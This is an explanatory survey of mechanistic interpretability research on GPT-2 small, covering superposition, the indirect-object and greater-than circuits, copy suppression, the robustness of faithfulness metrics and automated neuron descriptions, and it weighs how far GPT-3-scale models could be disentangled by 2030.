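# Mechanistic interpretability of GPT-2 and the prospects for disentangling GPT-3-scale models by 2030

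## GPT-2, GPT-3 and what it would mean to disentangle them

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs that predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI presented GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. Both are neural networks, so their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which an automatic training process adjusted over billions of words. No programmer wrote the methods these networks use to pick a plural verb or recall a capital city. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover those methods from the network itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the field's aim as a complete specification of what a network computes, perhaps one as explicit as pseudocode.

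Nobody has that for either model. A more modest goal is disentanglement, which means splitting a model's internal activity or its weights into parts that each do one understandable thing. Researchers have worked on disentangling GPT-2 for years, mostly its smallest version, and some hope to do the same for models like GPT-3 by the end of 2030. Whether they can depends partly on what counts as a model like GPT-3 and what counts as disentangled.

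### One token's path through GPT-2 small

A good model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after the text "The keys to the cabinet", so some information about the plural "keys" has to reach the position of "cabinet".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28* (Thomas, 2025) lists the settings of GPT-2 small: a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and vectors of 768 numbers. For the token "cabinet", the model looks up a row of 768 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix and adds a second row that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes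 the transformer, the design that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, in terms of this stream.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and each begins with 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to later ones. A head multiplies the vector at "cabinet" by one weight matrix to get a query of 64 numbers. It multiplies the vectors at "cabinet" and all earlier positions by another matrix to get a key of the same length for each position. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of 64, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. If "keys" gets a share of 0.8, the head multiplies a transformed copy of the vector at "keys" by 0.8 and adds the result to the stream at "cabinet", along with small amounts from the other positions. This could give the vector at "cabinet" the information that "keys" is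 plural.

The second half of each layer is a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's 768 numbers, applies a non-linear function that maps strongly negative values to about zero, and adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. A normalisation step rescales the vector before each block. After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the vector again and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and "are" gets the highest one if the model predicts correctly.

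Since every block only adds to the stream, the final vector is the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Ferrando and colleagues point out that one can apply the unembedding to each term separately to see how much each component directly raised the score of "are". The model is harder to take apart than this suggests, because a component may matter chiefly by changing the input of a later one, and its direct term does not include that effect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

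### Two models of one design

Most of the weights are in the matrices just described. If the stream has width d, each layer's attention heads together use four d × d matrices and its MLP uses two d × 4d matrices, for a total of 12d² weights. GPT-2 small has 85 million of these weights across all layers, plus 39 million in the embeddings. The same calculation for GPT-3, including embeddings, gives 174.6 billion.

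| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 20 | about 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 25 | about 2.6 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 96 | 12,288 | 96 | 3.14 × 10²³ |

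The GPT-3 row comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model. The GPT-2 parameter counts are OpenAI's, and the full set of GPT-2 shapes comes from Brain Drip, a study site that still gives the older counts of 117 and 345 million for the two smallest versions. But the formula above, applied to these shapes, reproduces OpenAI's counts to within about 0.1 per cent. *mGPT* (2022), a paper on a multilingual relative of the two models, also confirms the depth and width of GPT-2 XL.

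The table's compute figures are less certain for GPT-2 than for GPT-3. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication, and a common rule is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, with two for running the model forward and four for working out how to adjust it. Brown and colleagues knew that GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens. For GPT-2, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) uses a guess of 28 billion tokens, scaled up from the 40 gigabytes of GPT-2's training text. The table's GPT-2 figures apply the six-FLOP rule to that guess. The guess may well be too high, because Brown and colleagues count only 19 billion tokens in an enlarged successor of the same collection. But it also assumes a single pass through the text, and several passes would multiply the total. The GPT-2 figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

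GPT-2 and GPT-3 have nearly the same design. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's architecture but changed the attention pattern, so that layers with full attention alternate with layers whose heads attend to only part of the earlier text. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) treats this as the main architectural difference from its own models, which follow GPT-2 in using full attention throughout. It notes that above 100 billion parameters the change saves almost no compute, because the feed-forward layers use most of it. Brown and colleagues also trained a "GPT-3 Small" with the same width and number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. A method that works on GPT-2 can therefore run on GPT-3 in principle, but GPT-3 is much larger, with 9,216 attention heads to GPT-2 small's 144 and 4.7 million MLP neurons to its roughly 37,000.

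Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals, because they have to record the internal vectors, alter them and continue running the model. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages out of concern about misuse, starting with a public download of the 124-million-parameter version in February 2019. The medium and large versions followed in May and August, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the release of the largest to 5 November. The smallest version also takes the least compute to run, and Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes how Andrej Karpathy's code trains an equivalent from scratch for that price. Early release and low cost are probably the main reasons GPT-2 small became the standard model for this research, along with the fact that each published analysis makes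 later ones on the same model easier to compare.

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. Outsiders could send the model text and read its output, which let them test its behaviour but not study its internals. Any claim from outside the company about disentangling GPT-3 is therefore about an open model that stands in for it. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, a database of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP (roughly GPT-3's scale and above), includes candidates. Almost half of its models had downloadable weights at a time when Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute still had the largest open ones.

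### GPT-3-sized and GPT-3-level

The stand-in can resemble GPT-3 in its size or in its ability, and the two have come apart since 2020.

GPT-3 was undertrained by later standards. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates that a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters should train on 4.3 trillion or 12 trillion tokens, depending on the method of calculation. GPT-3 trained on 0.3 trillion. Developers have since moved towards small models trained on far more text. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that the open model Qwen3-1.7B trained on 36 trillion tokens and used 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. This is more compute than GPT-3 used, although Qwen3-1.7B has one per cent of GPT-3's parameters and is only slightly larger than GPT-2 XL.

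Algorithms have improved as well. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, adopts an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, six years of progress would cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of 729, to about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is close to the rough figure for GPT-2 XL. Training costs have also fallen. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019 and that he can now beat its score on a collection of 22 tests for about $73. Part of that saving must come from better chips.

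Compute is only an indirect measure of ability, and "GPT-3-level" is a vague term. One way to define it is by the scores Brown and colleagues reported. GPT-3 correctly guessed the last word of a passage 76.2 per cent of the time on the LAMBADA test with no examples, and it answered 71.2 per cent of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly with a few dozen examples. A small modern model has very likely caught up on tests like LAMBADA. Factual recall depends more on size, because a model has to store the facts, and Brown and colleagues found that TriviaQA scores rose smoothly with the number of parameters. A model of two billion parameters may write and reason better than GPT-3 did and still know less.

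So the prospects for 2030 may differ between the two readings. Disentangling a GPT-3-sized model means dealing with 96 layers and a stream of 12,288 numbers. A GPT-3-level model could be of a size that researchers already work with every day, but it would not necessarily be easy to disentangle. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 120 times as many tokens as GPT-3 with a hundredth of the weights, so it may have packed more into each dimension, though this is conjecture. Size has also become ambiguous. Trinity Large, which is on *UberWeb*'s list, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion to process any one token, so it takes more storage than GPT-3 but far less computation per token.

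### Features and superposition

Researchers usually take the parts of a model to be features rather than neurons or heads. A feature is a property of the input or context that the model represents and uses, such as "the subject is plural" or "this text is French". Bereska and Gavves add that a feature cannot be split into simpler independent factors, and warn that it need not match any human concept. Many researchers expect each feature to correspond to a direction in the residual stream or in a layer's neurons, so that the activation vector there is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present.

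Bereska and Gavves give the example of a polysemantic neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. This could happen simply because the feature directions don't line up with the neurons. In that case, a suitable rotation of the axes would separate the features, and a vector of 768 numbers would hold at most 768 of them. The superposition hypothesis describes a harder case, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

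Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how that can work. Give them arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

In its simplest form, the toy model that Bereska and Gavves describe stores a combination of features by adding up their arrows. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow and replacing any negative result with zero.

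If only A is present, the stored vector is (1, 0). The dot products are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The two negative values are interference, and setting them to zero gives the correct reading of A = 1, B = 0, C = 0. If A and B are both present, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87). After the same cutoff, the readings are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, so each feature present is read at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0) and all three readings are zero.

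Superposition suits rare features because they seldom coincide, and most things that a text can be about are rare. If each feature occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, two or more appear together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000, and the overlapping scheme has an average squared error of about 0.00015. A model that gave A and B a dimension each and dropped C would be wrong every time C occurred, with an average error of 0.01, about 66 times as large. If each feature instead occurs in half of all inputs, the overlapping scheme does worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.50 for the model that drops C.

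Both coordinates in the example are polysemantic. The first responds to all three features, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. Rotating the axes cannot fix this, because there are three features and only two axes. Because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width, researchers look for dictionaries with many more entries than the stream has dimensions. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few dictionary entries. These entries are called latents. They are part of the tool, and may or may not match features of the model.

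### Four meanings of "disentangled"

Someone who says they have disentangled a layer of GPT-2 into understandable parts may be making any of four claims, each stronger than the one before.

In the weakest sense, a model is disentangled if a dictionary of mostly readable latents exists for it. People or another language model label each latent based on the texts that activate it, then check whether the label predicts activation on new text. This test provides little information about what the dictionary leaves out, which could be a lot even if a thousand latents have clear labels.

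The second meaning is that the dictionary can replace the original activity without harming performance, and testing this reveals the remainder that the dictionary misses. Researchers run the model up to some layer, replace the real vector with the sum of latents, run the remaining layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. This test is easy to pass with a useless dictionary, since a perfect copy of the vector explains nothing. It is informative only when the latents are also readable and the swap covers more than one convenient layer.

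Even both together do not establish the third meaning, that the latents match the units the model computes with. In the two-dimensional example, four latents that point right, left, up and down would reproduce every vector exactly, so performance would not suffer. They could also be given sensible labels, since "up" is active only when B is present, "down" only when C is, "right" only when A is, and "left" when B or C occurs without A. Yet the model has three features at 120 degrees to one another, and only one of the four latents lies along any of them. Evidence on this point has to come from controls. Researchers can plant known features in a model and see whether the method recovers them, run the method on a network with random weights to see whether it finds just as much there, or train the dictionary twice and compare the results. They can also change one latent and check whether the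 model responds as it would if that latent were a unit of its own.

The fourth meaning is that people can explain and predict the model's behaviour from its parts. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding similarly, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Even an accurate dictionary for one layer is not enough, because it describes a state but does not explain how one state produces the next. The relevant evidence is a circuit, a chain of components traced from input to output, that reproduces the behaviour and lets people predict it correctly on inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

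The four meanings are ordered by ambition, but achieving a more ambitious one does not strictly require achieving the less ambitious ones. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well using circles that do not exist, and a dictionary of the wrong units might likewise support good predictions, at least for inputs close to those on which researchers built it. All four meanings are also matters of degree. A result may hold for one layer or for all of them, and for a single grammatical pattern or for ordinary text in general. Researchers have no agreed threshold at which a model counts as disentangled.

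## Circuits, heads and neurons analysed in GPT-2

Researchers have studied GPT-2's own components through case studies and surveys. Surveys cover every neuron or head in a model, but mostly just describe what each one responds to. Case studies explain more by tracing the heads and MLPs that produce one narrow behaviour, but their explanations apply only to a small range of text.

### How GPT-2 small finds an indirect object

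The best-known case study concerns incomplete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small arrives at the right name. They built test sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. For each sentence they compared the two names' logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the correct name in 99.3 per cent of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which looks for latents that distinguish the model's failures from its successes, puts the model's accuracy at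 only about 80 per cent, presumably because it compares the correct name with the whole vocabulary.

A model can solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out roughly this procedure. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject.

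| Class | Heads | Position where they act | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | this name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | the same, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that turns later heads away from "John" |
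| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | mostly names | little, unless the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which measures how much one head directly affects one chosen destination. To measure the effect of head 9.9 on the model's final scores, the experimenter runs the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", and records every head's output both times. The experimenter then runs the original sentence again, replacing head 9.9's output with its output on the copy and holding all the other heads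 at their original outputs. Because the other heads are fixed, any change in the logit difference comes from what head 9.9 sends to the output, either directly or through the MLPs. If the destination is another head's query, the experimenter saves the resulting query, inserts it into one more run, and lets the model compute everything after it normally.

Patching each head's path to the output identified five heads in the last three layers. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 increased it. The first three are the name movers, which on average give 59 per cent of their attention to the correct name. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector for a name after the first MLP and passed it through each head's output weights and the unembedding. The same name was among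 the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

This leaves open why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Patching paths into their queries led to the four S-inhibition heads, and with those four patched, the name movers' attention moved towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by inserting S-inhibition outputs from sentences in which one signal or both were wrong. The resulting logit difference was roughly

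2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it carries an unrelated name, and −1 if it carries the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed the formula gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16, so the model chose "John" about as firmly as it normally chooses "Mary". Position matters more than twice as much as identity. It is probably the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because adding text at the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged.

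The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so some earlier head must have brought the position of the first one there. By patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, Wang and colleagues found two kinds of head that do this. Duplicate-token heads attend straight from the second "John" to the first, while induction heads need two steps. At "went", a previous-token head records that "John" came just before. At the second "John", an induction head finds that record and attends to "went". In other text, induction heads use this match to predict that "went" will follow "John" again, but the later heads in this circuit use only the position. Patching the S-inhibition heads themselves lowered the logit difference. Giving the duplicate-token and induction heads outputs with the wrong position produced at least 88 per cent of that drop, while outputs with the right position and a different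 name produced less than 8 per cent.

To measure how much of the model's performance these heads account for, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over same-template sentences containing three different names. This average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, but removes the information about which name it is. The circuit alone had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87 per cent.

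A high faithfulness score was easy to get. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup heads or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, meaning that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still matched. The two matched when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a search for the worst case, adding one head at a time, found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing something important, but the heads in these sets came from several classes and did not make clear what it was.

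The circuit did better on minimality, which requires every head in it to matter. For each head, the team found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing that head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. Some heads had effects not much larger than that.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to correctly predict what kind of passage would cause errors. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence mentioned John instead. They conceded that someone could have thought of such passages without knowing the circuit.

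Their account leaves out the MLPs almost entirely. Removing any single MLP except the first had little effect on performance, but removing all the later ones left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the reason to future work. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they again found that a small set of heads had most of the direct effect on the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the names.

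### Backup heads and copy suppression

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads in the last three layers had begun to raise the score of "Mary", and the team chose the eight strongest as the backup name movers. Only four behave much like the originals. The others include two that copy both names equally and one that favours "John".

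Researchers call this compensation self-repair. It undermines ablation, a basic method of the field, which estimates how much a component matters from what the model loses without it. The name movers are mainly responsible for the output "Mary" in the intact model, but the 5 per cent drop makes them look unimportant. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause of self-repair might be dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards redundancy.

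The negative name movers were also puzzling because they lower the score of the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained them in *Copy Suppression* (2023) by studying one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. In their example, "All's fair in love and", earlier layers give "love" a high score as the next word because it has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more probable. In the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also occurred earlier, so head 10.7 lowers its score too. This works against the right answer in that task, but the same process improves the model's predictions overall on ordinary text.

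Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would add to the output if it attended to a given token. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell the most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the stream at the current position predicted a given token. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, it attended most to that same token.

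To find out how much of the head this mechanism explains, they deleted everything else the head does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the score of the token it attends to, and only for tokens among the 5 per cent that the model considered most likely at that point. They then compared the damage with the damage from removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether:

share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression kept) / (change with the head's direct effect removed)

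The change is the average KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The result was 76.9 per cent, and 88.1 per cent on the 1 per cent of text where the head matters most. McDougall and colleagues believed this was the first explanation of the main role of any component in a large language model across its whole training distribution. The explanation does not predict exactly when the head suppresses a token or how strongly.

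Copy suppression also accounts for part of the self-repair. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so their penalty disappears and the logit difference recovers somewhat. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution rose after removing the name movers, and the two negative heads supplied 39 per cent of the total. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers haven't already copied it. The signal they respond to is still unclear, because removing the predicted name's direction from their input made little difference to most of them.

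The team also found weaker copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so this form of self-repair does not require dropout. In GPT-2 medium, a weight-based test picked out two of the three most negative heads on the indirect object task. The mechanism therefore seems to recur in a larger model, although no one had analysed it there in the same detail.

The name "negative name mover" described what head 10.7 did on one set of templates, but its role turned out to be much more general. The labels of other heads in the circuit may be equally narrow. Wang and colleagues tested the previous-token and induction heads on random sequences of tokens, where they behaved as their names suggest, but neither study measured how much of what those heads do on ordinary text fits their labels.

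### Choosing a later year

All the components that researchers have traced in the indirect object circuit are attention heads. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a task that depends on the MLPs. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues added up the probabilities of all two-digit endings above that of the starting year and subtracted the probabilities of the rest. The difference averaged 81.7 per cent over 10,000 prompts.

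"How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" traces the circuit with path patching, using prompts in which the first year ends in 01. A component that receives "1701" should support nearly every ending, including ones like 20 that are wrong for the original prompt, so patching an important component visibly worsens the model's predictions. The circuit found this way includes the last four MLPs (8 to 11) and seven attention heads. Two of these heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the indirect object circuit.

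The heads attend to the "32" and copy it to the final position. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each MLP's output by the unembedding to see which years' scores it raised. MLPs 9 and 10 raised the scores of the years after 32, and MLP 11 raised those of roughly the next fifty. MLP 8 mostly affected the later MLPs. When the team gave the original prompt only to the circuit and the 01 version to the rest of the model, the probability difference was 72.7 per cent, or about 89 per cent of the original. When they did the reverse, it was −36.6 per cent, so the model gave wrong years more probability than correct ones.

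They then looked inside MLP 10. Most of its 3,072 neurons had almost no effect on the task. No single neuron could do it alone, because a neuron can only scale its fixed output, and the correct pattern of scores changes shape with the starting year. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough cutoff at the right year, and adding more made it sharper. This explains how the neurons' outputs combine, but not how each neuron activates for the right starting years. The MLPs' inputs were neatly ordered by year when plotted in two dimensions, but removing those dimensions changed performance very little, so this ordering does not seem to explain the activations.

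The circuit also works beyond its original template. It recovered 98.8 per cent of the model's performance on prompts about events that started in one year and ended in another, 88.9 per cent on price ranges, and 67.8 per cent on a rising list of years. Adding one MLP and two heads raised the last figure to 90.3 per cent.

GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. Given an event that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still predicts years after 1732, and path patching shows that the same components are involved. In other cases it fails to use the circuit where it would help, such as after "1732 is smaller than 17", when it repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues placed the mechanism between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

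### What a faithfulness score measures

These studies report that their circuits recover almost 90 per cent of performance, but the number depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. One study removes whole components and another removes only the connections between them. Researchers may replace a component's activity with zero, an average, or its activity on another sentence, either at all tokens or only at some.

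Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its connections but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Scores were lower when they replaced activity with that from a single other sentence rather than with an average, and when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations scored below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

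The circuit's score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 2 and 4. Averaging first gives 3 for both, a score of 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 200 and 80, which average to 140. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because very high and very low scores cancel, but it differs from the model on many individual sentences.

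The procedures disagree partly because different ablations require the circuit to perform different tasks, and not just because of noise. Replacing the rest of the model's activations with their average over sentences that all end in a name preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right one. Setting those activations to zero removes that information, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that the next word is a name.

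Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are therefore known. In one of them, a connection carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. The connection counted as necessary when they replaced its contents with zeros, but not when they used activity from another input. When they defined the correct circuit to match the ablation, all three automatic search methods they tested found it perfectly. They concluded that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined without a specified ablation and metric. The indirect object circuit's 87 per cent is therefore specific to one procedure and one set of templates.

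### Known circuits as test cases

The hand-traced circuits have become standard tests for automatic circuit discovery, in which a program scores the thousands of connections between components and keeps the important ones. *IBCircuit* (2026) proposes one such method and still runs its main comparisons on GPT-2 because the model is familiar from circuit research. One of its criteria is whether the method reproduces circuits from earlier papers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studies how much discovered circuits vary in GPT-2 small, measuring the overlap in their connections and their faithfulness at different sizes on the indirect object task, greater-than and subject–verb agreement.

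Automatically discovered circuits can be very sensitive to the wording of the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for indirect object circuits in GPT-2 separately for sentences that begin "Mary and John" and sentences that begin "John and Mary", with "John" as the giver in both. Using 5 per cent of the model's connections, a circuit found on the "Mary and John" sentences scored −0.12 for faithfulness on those sentences and 0.20 on the "John and Mary" ones. A circuit found on the "John and Mary" sentences scored −0.25 on "Mary and John" and 0.12 on "John and Mary". If 1 stands for the full model's performance, as is usual, neither circuit does the task. Both scored higher on the "John and Mary" order, and Miller and colleagues had found the same difference for the hand-traced circuit.

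A circuit search can also require a high faithfulness score. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, with GPT-2 small as a baseline. For each model it tries larger and larger circuits and keeps the smallest one with at least 85 per cent faithfulness. Every chosen circuit will therefore have faithfulness near or above 85 per cent, so the informative result is the number of connections in each circuit.

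The indirect object circuit now has a further weakness as a test, because a language model used as an automated researcher could appear to discover the circuit when it is partly remembering published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5. The account describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads more or less correctly, but credits the work to Anthropic, when most of the team was at Redwood Research. It also gives head 5.8 as a standard example of an induction head, although Wang and colleagues found the behaviour much clearer in head 5.5.

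### Describing every neuron

Tracing circuits by hand takes weeks or months of skilled work, and GPT-2 XL alone has 307,200 MLP neurons. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all of them. GPT-4 first receives pieces of text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). The Decoder, a news site, quotes one description: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then receives only the description and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows a successful case, in which GPT-4 described a layer 5 neuron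 as responding to citations and the neuron was active on a biblical reference.

OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of GPT-4's neuron descriptions scored poorly, though over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Human descriptions scored better. Most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting ones. The method also did worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

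Even the best descriptions were less accurate than their scores suggest. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neurons chosen at random from the 1,700, about 0.6 per cent of the total, whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. In newly written sentences, the neurons responded to 64 per cent of the words that fit their descriptions. The descriptions covered 50 per cent of the text collected because it activated the neurons. A neuron described as responding to days of the week, for example, was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

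The original score misses such errors because it uses only ten texts, five where the neuron is most active and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and a description that says "2000 and 2001". The description is half wrong, but this lowers the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001", which is very unlikely. EleutherAI, an open-model research group, makes the same criticism of random counterexamples. Among the 300 neurons, descriptions with higher scores were not more accurate.

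Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing a neuron's activation affects how the model uses the concept that GPT-4 assigned to that neuron. If a neuron represents years, for example, changing its activation while the model completes "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer. They found little or no such effect. One likely reason is that the information is spread over many neurons. A simple classifier trained to recognise a described concept from 16 neurons did only slightly better with neurons whose descriptions matched the concept than with 16 random neurons from the same layer.

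OpenAI acknowledges that describing the input that activates a neuron does not show what the neuron does. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might prepare the model for a capital letter or help it count sentences. The survey produced an entry for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but it explained very few of them, even if explaining a neuron only means predicting when it is active.

### Neurons that recur, and a reading of every head

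*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for neurons worth explaining by comparing every neuron across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. On 100 million tokens, between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning that a neuron in another model was consistently active on the same inputs. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, this would be about 370 to 1,840 neurons. Universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation and fell into a small number of families. Gurnee and colleagues also found from the weights that some switch off an attention head, some make the model's next-token prediction more or less certain, and some raise or lower the scores of a particular set of tokens.

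*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked such neurons through the training of five models. They appear early and become more common, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80 per cent of them are still universal at later stages. Removing them significantly raises the model's prediction error. It is less clear why the other 95 per cent or more of neurons are not universal. They may represent features that only one of the models learned, or all five models may have learned much the same features but spread them over their neurons in different ways, as one would expect from superposition.

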